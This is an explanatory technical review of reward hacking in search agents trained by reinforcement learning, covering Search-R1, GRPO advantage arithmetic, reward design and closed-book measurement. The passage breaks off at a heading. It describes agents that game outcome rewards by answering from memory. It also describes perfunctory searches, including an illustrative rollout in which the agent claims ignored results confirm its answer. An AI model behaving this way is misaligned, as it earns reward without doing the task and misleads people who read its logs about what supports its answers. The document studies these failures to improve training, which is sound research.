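# Answering from memory as reward hacking in search agents trained by reinforcement learning

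## Search agents, outcome rewards and the ways to answer from memory

A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning, writing search queries and reading results before it answers a question. Searching makes up for the limits of the model's parametric memory, which is what it can state from its trained weights alone. That memory lacks anything newer than the training data and covers obscure subjects poorly. Developers first built search agents by writing elaborate prompts or by training a model to imitate recorded examples of good searching. Since early 2025, many have used reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

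Most of these systems use an outcome reward, a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. An agent that has the answer in memory can therefore get the full reward while ignoring what it retrieved, or without searching. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect.

### The loop in Search-R1

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) described the training set-up that much later work copies or uses as a baseline. The models were openly available Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which were given a short prompt. The prompt tells the model to reason between a pair of markers whenever it receives new information. If the model finds that it lacks some knowledge, it may write a search query between a second pair of markers, any number of times. The prompt also includes the sentence "If you find no further external knowledge needed, you can directly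 provide the answer". Jin and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions minimal so that any habit of searching would come from training and could be observed there.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, from the prompt to the final answer. The model writes until it finishes a query or an answer. If it finishes a query, the surrounding program pauses it, sends the query to the search engine and inserts the top three passages into the text between markers. The model then continues writing. If it produces neither a valid query nor a valid answer, the program inserts a line telling it that its action was wrong and that it should rethink. The model can take up to four actions. In the algorithm as printed, the answer counts as one of them, which leaves room for three searches.

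The search engine covers a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), which uses the same set-up, reports that its own snapshot has about 21 million entries. The retriever, the E5 model, converts queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages closest to the query.

Jin and colleagues print a rollout in which a search agent is asked for the city and state where the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance, was born. The agent searched for the fragrance and received a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and received a passage giving McComb, Mississippi. After a third, unnecessary search for the location of McComb, it gave the right answer. A model that the same team trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine answered the same question with Houston,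 after writing that the singer was Beyoncé.

### The question sets

Jin and colleagues trained on two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested on seven that are used throughout this field. Questions in three of the seven mostly need a single fact. The other four sets are "multi-hop", meaning that they require a chain of questions in which each depends on the answer to the one before.

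- Natural Questions consists of real queries that people typed into Google, with answers taken from Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA collects trivia questions written by quiz enthusiasts.
- PopQA asks about people, places and works that range from famous to very obscure, using facts from the Wikidata database.
- HotpotQA holds questions that crowd workers wrote to connect separate Wikipedia articles; its development set (the held-out part that researchers use for testing) has 7,405.
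- 2WikiMultiHopQA builds its multi-hop questions from Wikipedia and Wikidata, with 12,576 in the development set.
- MuSiQue composes its questions by chaining simpler ones together, and its development set has 2,417.
- Bamboogle is a hand-written set of 125 two-step questions that a popular internet search engine could not answer.

The sizes come from *ReSearch*, in which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a similar agent at about the same time. They trained it on MuSiQue alone and discarded the context documents that come with HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, so the agent had to find its own documents.

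### The reward and the training algorithm

The reward in Search-R1 is exact match:

$$r = \mathrm{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{\text{pred}} \text{ equals a reference answer after normalisation} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_{\text{pred}}$ is the text the model placed between its answer markers and $a_{\text{gold}}$ is the reference answer. Normalisation removes differences such as capitals and punctuation. The formula leaves out the queries, passages and reasoning, so two rollouts that end in the same answer earn the same reward. Chen and colleagues used a softer score, the F1 overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference, and gave 0.1 to a wrong answer in the correct format. Their reward also ignores the evidence.

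Exact match also gives zero to both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, so guessing from memory can raise the reward but never lower it. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that training with this reward made Qwen2.5-7B less likely to decline to answer. Before Search-R1 training, the model declined 47% of a set of questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted. Within 100 training steps, that share fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the random seed.

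By default, Search-R1 turns these zeros and ones into weight updates with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial rollout. The advantage is the reward the rollout actually received minus the critic's prediction. PPO makes tokens, the word fragments that a model writes, more likely when their advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. It also clips each update, so moving a token's probability more than about 20% from its old value does not increase the objective further. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

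Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples several rollouts of the same question, five in Search-R1, and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose three of the five rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. The three correct rollouts get the same advantage even if one found its answer in a passage, another searched but ignored the results, and the third never searched. GRPO applies that advantage to every token the model wrote in the rollout, so a useless query in a correct rollout is reinforced as much as a query that found the answer.

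A rollout includes retrieved passages that the model did not write. If training treated them like the rest of the text, it would push the model towards reproducing Wikipedia paragraphs. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, leaving them out when computing the update. Their 7-billion-parameter agent scored 0.431 on average with masking and 0.343 without it. The model still has the passages in its context when it writes its next words, and those words count in the update, so masking should not by itself teach the agent to disregard what it retrieves.

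### Skipped search, perfunctory search and ignored evidence

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as "exploiting misspecified objectives to achieve high reward while violating the designer's true intent". It connects reward hacking with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking its underlying goal once someone optimises it hard enough. An outcome reward is such a measure. Trainers want an agent that finds things out, but they reward it for correct answers, and a model can answer many questions correctly without finding anything out.

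Three made-up rollouts show the forms that answering from memory takes. In each, the agent must name the city where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born. The architect, Jørn Utzon, was born in Copenhagen and grew up in Aalborg.

In a skipped search, the agent makes no search call. It reasons that the architect was Utzon, a Dane born in Copenhagen, answers "Copenhagen", and receives a reward of 1.

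In a perfunctory search, the agent queries the search tool but doesn't use the results in its answer. It first reasons that the architect was Utzon and that he was born in Copenhagen, then sends the query "Jørn Utzon born Copenhagen". The three passages returned cover the building's roof shells and cost, and none mentions a birthplace. The agent writes that the results confirm its view, answers "Copenhagen" and again receives a reward of 1.

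Ignored evidence is a relevant document that the search engine returned but that did not influence the answer. Suppose this time that the model remembers Utzon as born in Aalborg. The agent searches for his birthplace, and the first passage gives it as Copenhagen, but the agent answers "Aalborg" and gets a reward of 0. If the model had remembered Copenhagen, it could have ignored the passage in the same way and earned 1, and nobody could have detected the problem from the score or the log. Most ignored evidence on familiar questions probably goes undetected for this reason.

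Perfunctory search and ignored evidence can occur together, because a perfunctory search sometimes retrieves the right document. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, treat the two as one pattern, which they call prior-driven reasoning. The agent forms a hypothesis from memory and then uses retrieval only to confirm it. In their account, giving such rollouts the full reward strengthens the habit.

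### Is it a hack?

The skipped search above complies with the wording of the Search-R1 prompt, which lets the agent answer directly if it finds that it needs no external knowledge. ReSearch's prompt likewise offers the search tool for use "if needed". *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the early systems, including Search-R1 and ReSearch, as teaching models to call a search engine "only when necessary". By that description, answering an easy question from memory is the intended result.

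A good deal of work goes further and treats unnecessary searching as the fault. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two problems with it: wasted computation and hallucinations caused by irrelevant passages. It also finds that search makes models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, add that every query exposes an agent to malicious pages and may leak private data. When they re-ran the published Search-R1 model, it searched on every question, although on average it could answer 27.6% of them correctly without searching.

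Several training methods build this preference into the reward. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes OTC-PO, which subtracts a penalty for tool use. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes two others. IKEA favours correct answers that took fewer retrievals. R1-Searcher++ rewrites retrieved facts as if the model had recalled them, deliberately moving knowledge from search results into memory so that the model will need fewer lookups later. When a reward is designed to encourage answering from memory, a correct answer from memory is not reward hacking.

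Ma and colleagues take the opposite view. They call it tool-call hacking when an agent earns high training reward by formatting its tool calls correctly and getting answers right, while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. One sign is that the agent relies on one tool or one fixed calling pattern whatever the question. Another is that its reasoning and answer stay the same when someone changes the meaning of the returned text. They consider retrieval especially vulnerable. When an agent runs code, the output usually goes straight into the answer and an error is easy to see. A retrieved passage affects the answer only through the model's reading of it, and an agent can imitate that reading.

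Two things about this definition deserve care. The first is its scope. It describes agents that call tools and then disregard the results, so it covers perfunctory search and ignored evidence much better than it covers skipped search. The second is its account of the cause. Ma and colleagues blame training signals that mainly reward the act of calling tools, and the reward they have in mind is a weighted sum,

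$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

where the first term pays for well-formed output. Search-R1 has no format term and pays nothing for a call. Yet Jin and colleagues found that their agent searched more as training went on, and Lin, Chen and colleagues found that the finished agent always searched. The likelier explanation there is that searching costs the agent nothing and helps on average, so it becomes a habit that carries over to questions where it does nothing.

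The causal test can also penalise an agent for rejecting false evidence. Suppose an agent correctly remembers that Utzon was born in Copenhagen and retrieves a page that wrongly says Oslo. If it still answers Copenhagen, it has failed to respond to a meaningful change in the evidence, but many users would be glad that it did. *KbSD* (2026) takes a middle position that allows for such cases. Whether an agent should rely on memory, the documents or both depends on how reliable each is for the question. Since each can be reliable or unreliable, there are four combinations, each with its own correct behaviour.

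Everyone in the dispute would accept some version of "search when you need to", but it is hard to determine when a search is needed. Lin, Chen and colleagues label a question "search not needed" when the model answers it correctly with the search tool removed. For training they use a stricter test, sampling several answers from memory and requiring a minimum share to be correct, which weeds out lucky guesses. Both checks require the reference answer. A deployed agent has no reference answer, so it has to judge its own memory by how sure it seems. Labels made once from the original model can also go out of date because, as *SAAS* (2026) notes, questions that need outside evidence at the start of training may become answerable from memory by the end.

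Even advocates of efficient search recognise that discouraging searches can lead to reward hacking. Lin, Chen and colleagues warn that an agent penalised for each call may avoid searches it needs because doing so increases its reward. *CARE-PO* (2026) mentions proposals to reward individual calls to counter policies that cut them indiscriminately. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists "No Search" among the deficient behaviours of agents trained on outcome rewards alone, meaning that the agent avoids the search tool "even when the question requires external or up-to-date information".

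### What makes a memory answer a fault

Reward hacking is defined by the designer's intent, so the same rollout can be a hack in one project and a success in another. A developer building a cheap general assistant may accept "Copenhagen" from memory. But one training an agent to work over a hospital's records or this week's news wants grounding, meaning answers based on the retrieved documents, and uses public quiz questions only as practice. Answering those questions from memory then earns reward for a skill that will not transfer, because the model has no memory of the records or the news.

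An answer from memory may also be outdated or wrong. In Search-R1's training environment, the model's memory may be more recent than its documents, since the Qwen2.5 models date from 2024 and the Wikipedia snapshot from 2018. In use, with a live search engine, the documents will normally be newer. Wrong answers are a larger worry than outdated ones. The model that placed the singer of "Curious" in Houston answered without expressing uncertainty, and Guo and colleagues expect the most damage on little-known facts, where memory is uncertain or invented and a good document in the context goes unused.

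A perfunctory search also misleads people who read the agent's log. They see a query, three passages and an answer, and assume that the passages support the answer, which they will discover is false only if they check. Lin, Chen and colleagues argue that in finance and medicine users must understand why an agent relied on its memory or consulted outside information. Skipping the search is the least harmful of the three behaviours in this respect, because readers can see from the log that the agent retrieved no documents. Rewarding search calls without checking whether the agent uses the results could turn skipped searches into perfunctory ones and leave users worse informed.

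## When an outcome reward pays for answering from memory

Training with an outcome reward pushes an agent towards whichever method gives the right answer more often, searching or answering from memory, and the more accurate method varies by question.

### The break-even condition

Take one question, and the model as it stands at one moment of training. Let $p_{\text{mem}}$ be its chance of answering correctly without searching, $p_{\text{search}}$ its chance after searching, and $c$ whatever the reward subtracts for the search. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected reward is $p_{\text{mem}}$ for a direct answer and $p_{\text{search}} - c$ for a search. The reward favours searching only if

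$$p_{\text{search}} - c > p_{\text{mem}}$$

Search-R1 charges nothing for a query, so $c = 0$ and only the two chances matter.

The chance after searching depends on the retriever as well as the model. Let $\rho$ be the retrieval recall, which is the share of rollouts in which the retrieved text contains a reference answer. Let $u$ be the chance that the agent answers correctly when the text does contain it, and $f$ the chance when it doesn't. Then

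$$p_{\text{search}} = \rho\,u + (1-\rho)\,f$$

If an agent could ignore useless passages and answer from memory, $f$ would roughly equal $p_{\text{mem}}$. The gain from a free search would then be $\rho(u - p_{\text{mem}})$, which is positive whenever the agent reads more accurately than it remembers, so searching would almost never do worse than answering from memory.

Irrelevant passages mislead real agents, so searching can lower their accuracy on questions they could answer from memory. Suppose a model names Jørn Utzon's birthplace correctly 90% of the time from memory. If it searches, the retriever finds the fact in 60% of rollouts, and the agent then answers correctly 95% of the time. In the other 40%, the distracting passages cut its accuracy to 60%. Searching therefore gives an overall accuracy of 0.57 + 0.24 = 0.81, and an outcome reward favors answering from memory by nine points.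 For an architect the model barely knows, its accuracy from memory ($p_{\text{mem}}$) and its accuracy after a failed search ($f$) might both be 5%. The same retriever then gives 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59, far above the 0.05 from memory.

Retrieval sometimes hurts accuracy. Jin and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, with and without three retrieved passages in its prompt. The passages raised its exact-match score from 0.198 to 0.327 on Natural Questions but lowered it from 0.253 to 0.160 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

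The number of passages also matters during training. The team's 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.375 over the seven question sets when each search returned one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They suspect that one passage too often misses the answer, a low $\rho$ in the notation above. With five, the training reward climbed fastest over the first 200 steps and then declined. They guess that the extra noise taught the agent that retrieved text is often not worth using. They did not test this, but the break-even condition predicts it when $f$ falls.

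### Ten rollouts of one question

GRPO's comparisons within a group act on this condition. Take a group of ten rollouts, five that answer directly and five that search.

Suppose the model knows the answer to a question but the retriever is noisy. All five rollouts that answer directly are correct, and three of the five that search are correct. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.8)/0.4 = +0.5, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.8)/0.4 = −2. The direct rollouts average +0.5 and the searching rollouts average (3 × 0.5 − 2 × 2)/5 = −0.5, so the update makes the model more likely to skip the search.

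In another example, the model doesn't know the answer. All the direct rollouts are wrong, but three of the five searching rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so the normalized reward is about +1.53 for a correct rollout and −0.65 for a wrong one. The direct rollouts average −0.65 and the searching ones +0.65, so the update makes searching more likely.

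Both results come from one formula. If a share $q$ of the group answers directly, and $\hat p_{\text{mem}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{search}}$ are the success rates within the group, then

$$\bar A_{\text{direct}} = \frac{(1-q)(\hat p_{\text{mem}} - \hat p_{\text{search}})}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{search}} = \frac{-q\,(\hat p_{\text{mem}} - \hat p_{\text{search}})}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If all ten rollouts are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all ten are wrong. A question that the agent answers correctly by either route gives it no reason to search and no reason to stop.

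The formula also shows why a search habit, once formed, is hard to unlearn. When $q$ is zero, there is no direct rollout to compare with, so training can't reinforce answering from memory even where it would have done better. If the agent answers directly 2% of the time, about 90% of groups of five will contain no direct rollout.

In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found training groups in which memory probably decided the reward. They checked the supporting documents listed for three multi-hop question sets and found that 295,331 were missing from the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on evidence that the search engine could not return. If correct answers came only from evidence, every rollout on those questions would fail and none would affect the weights. Yet their Search-R1 agent answered 1,697 of them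 correctly at least once, and on 831 every rollout in the group was correct.

Neither those 831 questions nor the 1,624 on which every rollout failed produced an advantage. In the remaining 866 mixed groups, about a tenth of the training set, GRPO reinforced the correct rollouts even though the documents they needed were absent. Three other training algorithms produced between 698 and 890 such groups. Memory is the most likely source of most of these correct answers. Some may have been lucky guesses, since many comparison questions in these sets have only two possible answers, and others may have come from a passage outside the official list.

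Restoring the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the algorithms. It is less clear that rewarding guesses had caused the lower scores. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the unanswerable questions instead, the Search-R1 agent scored about 46 with either version of Wikipedia, compared with 49.5 when it trained on all 9,000 questions with their evidence restored. Much of the benefit may come from having more usable questions.

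### Why a perfunctory search earns the same

Suppose the five direct rollouts on the known question each send a query, ignore the passages and answer from memory. Their rewards are still all ones, so their average advantage is still +0.5, and that of the five rollouts that tried to use the passages is still −0.5. The update now reinforces searching and then ignoring the results.

A correct answer earns the same reward whether the agent read it or remembered it. At $c = 0$, a perfunctory search earns the same reward as no search, so an agent that habitually calls the search tool gains nothing by stopping.

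The arithmetic supports the concern of Guo and colleagues about rewarding perfunctory searches, but training favors perfunctory search over real search only on questions where memory is more accurate than reading. Where the two are equally accurate, both kinds of search become more common together, and where the model can't answer from memory, training favors real search. Whether an agent learns to read therefore depends a good deal on the mix of training questions, since a set full of familiar questions gives it little practice at reading.

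### Search-R1's scores with and without search

Jin and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model twice on the same questions, once with the search engine and once without. The second version could improve only at answering from memory. The table gives exact-match scores for both versions and for the model before training. The third column comes from *SAAS*, which also tested Qwen2.5-7B without search but had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was right.

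| Question set | Before training, no search (exact match) | Before training, no search (GPT-4 judge) | RL without a search engine | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.134 | 0.282 | 0.297 | 0.480 |
| TriviaQA | 0.408 | 0.557 | 0.539 | 0.638 |
| PopQA | 0.140 | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.457 |
| HotpotQA | 0.183 | 0.283 | 0.242 | 0.433 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.250 | 0.257 | 0.273 | 0.382 |
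| MuSiQue | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.083 | 0.196 |
| Bamboogle | 0.120 | 0.400 | 0.296 | 0.432 |
| Average | 0.181 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.431 |

Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly without search tools. Reinforcement learning without a search engine more than doubled it on Natural Questions, from 0.134 to 0.297, and raised it from 0.183 to 0.242 on HotpotQA. The model probably learned to give answers in the form that exact match accepts, a bare name or date instead of a sentence, since a reward of zeros and ones could hardly have taught it that many new facts.

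The GPT-4 scores give a rough estimate of this effect. On Natural Questions, the untrained model scored 0.282 when judged by GPT-4, 14.8 points higher than by exact match. Training raised the exact-match score by 16.3 points, so format could account for most of that gain. On HotpotQA, the judged score before training is higher than the exact-match score after it, so format could account for the whole gain. These estimates are generous because GPT-4 also accepts paraphrases that exact match would reject from the trained model. The two teams may also have prompted the model differently. PopQA is an exception, since the exact-match score after training is about three points higher than the judged score before it. Either the model became better at recalling obscure facts or, more probably, it became more willing to guess.

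The scores for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, support the same conclusion. With this prompting, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions fell from 0.134 to 0.048, and the 3-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.134 to 0.015. Each model had the same weights, and so the same stored facts, under both prompts.

Differences in how models phrase their answers also inflate the apparent gain from search. Compared with the untrained model, the instruction-tuned version of Search-R1 gained an average of 20.4 points by exact match, but *SAAS* reports a gain of 13.8 points with GPT-4 as judge. It is fairer to compare the versions trained with and without search, because both had learned how to phrase an answer. In that comparison, search adds 18.3 points on Natural Questions, 19.1 on HotpotQA and 15.5 on average.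 Even these gains may be somewhat high. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Search-R1 as closely as they could and got an average score of 0.403 instead of 0.431, with a lower HotpotQA score of 0.361.

### Why agents learn to search every time

Searching beat not searching on all seven sets at this model size. If one policy had to cover every question, always searching would be the right choice under this reward.

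Memory is enough for many of the questions in that average. The model without a search engine answered 54% of TriviaQA and 30% of Natural Questions correctly. On a question it reliably gets right, searching can at best match its accuracy from memory. An agent that searched only when its memory was unreliable would lose nothing on those questions and would avoid some misleading passages. The table doesn't show how many questions fall into this group, because one version may get questions right that the other gets wrong. Sampling several answers per question gives a better estimate of $p_{\text{mem}}$.

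In smaller models, answering from memory can score higher on average than searching. Jin and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agent answered 8.8% of Bamboogle correctly after training with search, while a version without a search engine answered 22.4%. Bamboogle is tiny, so these scores amount to 11 and 28 correct answers. On MuSiQue the gap was smaller, at 4.9% with search and 5.5% without. Both results come from the base model, and search scored higher on both sets when the team started from the instruction-tuned version. A model has to be able to follow a chain of evidence before search helps on multi-hop questions.

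Outcome-reward training nonetheless tends to produce agents that search on almost every question. In Jin and colleagues' run, searching increased after the first 100 steps, once the agent had dropped its filler text, and the reward rose substantially too. In a similar run reported in *SAAS*, the share of rollouts without a search fell to nearly zero by step 50. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, though some of that rise may again be due to format. Either way, the agent had almost stopped skipping searches well before its measured closed-book accuracy peaked.

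The advantage formula suggests why. An agent starts a search with much the same few tokens whatever the question, so the updates from all questions change the same habit. Early in training, unfamiliar questions outnumber familiar ones, and their updates strongly favour searching. Updates from familiar questions favour answering from memory only when the retriever misleads the agent. When searching and answering from memory both succeed, familiar questions contribute nothing. Before the direct rollouts disappear, the model would have to learn to recognise in advance which questions it knows, or it could not learn a different habit for each kind. This would explain the finding by Lin, Chen and colleagues that a published Search-R1 model searched on every question.

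The training algorithm affects how many searches the agent makes, but apparently not whether it searches at all. Xu and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE on the 7-billion-parameter model. PPO settled at about two searches per question on both easy and hard sets, while GRPO and REINFORCE averaged just over one on the single-fact sets, including TriviaQA, where memory is strongest. Accuracy was similar, at 0.422 for PPO, 0.433 for GRPO and 0.437 for REINFORCE. Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's extra searches to its critic, which has trouble predicting such a sparse reward over a long rollout and so fails to mark redundant searches as useless.

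### Partial credit and the collapse into silence

Exact match is a strict score. Xu and colleagues show a rollout about the first Curious George book in which the retrieved passage gives 1941 and the reference answer is 1939, so an agent that followed its evidence would get no reward. Many later systems use softer scores, which change the value of a guess. Under these, the two probabilities in the break-even condition become expected scores.

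Cover exact match gives full credit if the reference appears anywhere in the answer. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) adopted it because exact match was too strict, but found that the model then wrote longer answers, which are more likely to contain the reference. The paper therefore counts any answer of more than ten words as wrong. A short hedge can still earn full credit, as "Copenhagen or Aalborg" would on the Utzon question. This helps an agent guessing from memory more than one that has retrieved the birthplace. Under F1, the word-overlap score, the same hedge earns 0.5.

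Xu and colleagues compared F1 and exact match as rewards, using PPO and a shortened prompt that left out the instruction to reason before each action. The agent rewarded by F1 gave slightly longer answers and averaged 0.391 on exact match, against 0.422 for the agent rewarded by exact match. It also scored lower on F1 itself, at 0.471 against 0.496.

During training, the overall score and the share of rollouts that gave any answer both dropped sharply, while accuracy among the rollouts that did answer stayed fairly steady. The score fell because the agent answered less often, not because its answers got worse. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong answer both score zero, so the policy drifts towards the simpler behaviour of producing none.

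This explanation is incomplete. Under F1, silence scores no better than a wrong answer, and a partly right answer gets partial credit. Exact match also gives silence zero, yet the exact-match run did not collapse. *EchoSpec* found nearly the reverse under exact match, where the published Search-R1 model declined to answer 5 to 15 percentage points less often than its base model on all seven question sets. An outcome reward doesn't seem to determine what the agent does with questions it cannot answer correctly, which seems to depend on other features of the run. The rollout about Curious George, from a run with exact match and Search-R1's longer prompt, also ended without an answer, after the agent wrote "1941" over and over as its reasoning.

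Their remedy, F1+, subtracts a small penalty for each missing action:

$$R_{\text{F1+}} = R_{\text{F1}} - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{I}[\text{no answer}]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Training stabilised, and the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.429 on exact match and 0.525 on F1, ahead of both alternatives. The 3-billion-parameter agent improved from 0.288 with plain F1 to 0.321. The comparison adds both penalties at once, so it can't show whether the penalty for omitting a search helped, and only the other penalty acts directly on the collapse.

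### Small charges with large effects

In the break-even condition, the penalty for omitting a search is equivalent to setting $c = -0.1$. Searching is then favoured whenever $p_{\text{search}} > p_{\text{mem}} - 0.1$, so in theory the penalty changes the decision only where memory is ahead by less than ten percentage points. But it also breaks the tie between skipping a search and running a pointless one. On a question the model knows, a direct correct answer now earns 0.9, and the same answer after a pointless query earns 1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing actions carries a theoretical risk of reward hacking, and pointless queries are the obvious form it would take.

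GRPO would magnify the effect. Suppose all ten rollouts are right, five answering directly and five after a perfunctory search. Without the penalty, every advantage is zero. With it, the mean reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the direct rollouts get −1 and the perfunctory ones get +1. Because GRPO divides by the spread within the group, a difference of a tenth of a point has twice the effect of the two failed searches in the first worked example. Xu and colleagues used PPO for this comparison, which does not rescale rewards for each question, so the effect was presumably weaker there.

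The same magnification makes a penalty for searching backfire. *SAAS* describes a run with a fixed penalty on search calls. The agent's searches declined sharply, its accuracy stayed below that of the plain outcome reward, and training collapsed around step 250. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and all ten rollouts on a hard question are wrong. The direct guesses receive 0 and the searching rollouts −0.1, so the guesses get an advantage of +1 just for not searching. The agent would have learned nothing from this question without the penalty, but now it learns to stop searching on the hard questions where it most needs to search. The reward that *SAAS* proposes avoids this by adjusting for searches only when the answer is fully correct. *R1-Searcher++* also adds a term that encourages the model to retrieve less.

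### Reward shape in a small agent

GRPO can learn only when rollouts in the same group receive different rewards, and small models often fail on every rollout. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested how much this matters with Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained it on MuSiQue with GRPO in groups of five and changed only the reward. The first reward was exact match and the second was F1. The third, which is close to the ReSearch reward, was F1 but gave 0.1 for a wrong answer in valid format. They ran each version with three random seeds and tested every saved model on the seven question sets.

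The untrained model averaged 0.092 on exact match. Within the first 180 steps, which every run completed, the best saved models averaged 0.271 with the exact-match reward, 0.305 with the F1 reward and 0.307 with the format reward. The exact-match reward led to the lowest score for all three seeds, even though it directly optimised exact match.

Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the exact-match reward gave no signal for too many groups of rollouts. Early in training, only about 4.7% of rollouts were exactly right. If each of the five rollouts in a group had that chance, about 79% of groups would have no correct answer and so contribute nothing to the update. The true share would be higher, because successes cluster on the easier questions. F1 gives these wrong answers different rewards depending on how many words they got right. The exact-match runs did have the smallest updates, but the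 team did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

Most of the shortfall on multi-hop questions came from unfinished rollouts. On these questions, agents trained on exact match ended 22.8% of their rollouts without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for agents trained on F1 and 5.0% for those trained with the format reward. Among completed rollouts with two searches, the exact-match agents were the most accurate, at 0.386.

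A limit on rollout length makes $c$ positive for agents that search many times, even when the reward has no penalty per call. Each rollout was limited to 8,192 tokens, including retrieved passages. At the start of training, 62% to 68% of rollouts hit the limit, and nearly all of those scored zero. In the longest runs, the agent with the F1 reward cut its tool calls from 6.6 to 3.4 per question, while the one with the exact-match reward still made 6.2. Searching less does not explain the agents' accuracy, however, because in seven of the nine runs the saved models that searched more also scored higher.

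The ranking of the rewards is tentative. The chance that one pre-chosen reward comes last for all three seeds by luck is 1 in 27, and less favourable ways of counting give 2 or 3 in 27. The team picked the best saved model using the same questions on which it reported scores, and by its own estimate only one of the three gaps clearly exceeds the resulting noise. In the one run that lasted a full pass through the training data, exact match recovered to 0.318 and overtook the format reward, so it may just need more training.

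The result also conflicts with that of Xu and colleagues, who found that plain F1 did worse than exact match. Jayadas and colleagues attribute the difference to the collapse into silence, which did not occur in their F1 runs, but they do not know what triggers it. Neither team's comparison settles whether one of these rewards makes an agent rely more on its documents. With the first seed, the format reward raised the share of answer words that also appeared in the retrieved passages from 0.830 to 0.885. But an agent that answers "Copenhagen" from memory after retrieving a page that mentions Copenhagen would score just as well.

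## Measuring how much of a benchmark the model already knows

The break-even condition depends on $p_{\text{mem}}$, the model's chance of answering a question correctly without searching. A closed-book test estimates this chance across a whole benchmark. It also provides a baseline for a search agent's score. A score of 60% with a search engine is impressive if the same model gets 10% without one, but much less so if it gets 50%.

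### Running a closed-book test

To measure what the model already knows, researchers can run the agent without any search tools, keeping the same scoring rule, answer-format instructions and sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in the choice of each word). The only edit the prompt needs is to remove the offer of a search tool, because otherwise the model may write a query and stop. Further edits can distort the score, as asking for step-by-step reasoning did with Qwen2.5.

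Closed-book accuracy is the average score over several sampled answers to each question. The test is worth running on both the original model and the trained agent. The first result shows how much reward the model could earn from memory at the start of training, and the second is the fairer baseline for the agent's score with search.

Subtracting a model's score without search from its score with search can mislead. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without search and 60 with it. It may have kept all 40 and answered 20 more, or it may have lost 10 because of misleading passages and answered 30 more. On the 60 questions it got wrong without search, its success rate with search is 33% in the first case and 50% in the second. That rate reflects searching ability better than the 20-point gain does.

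A second measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a question is correct. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, estimate it by drawing $K$ samples for each of $N$ questions and counting the correct ones, $C_i$, for question $i$:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{\binom{K-C_i}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}\right)$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model gives 8 answers to a question and 2 are correct. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them use only the six wrong answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. For the same question, pass@1 is 2/8 = 0.25.

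In GRPO training, the group size is a natural choice of $k$. With groups of five, pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five rollouts answering from memory would earn a reward.

### What 1,024 samples measure

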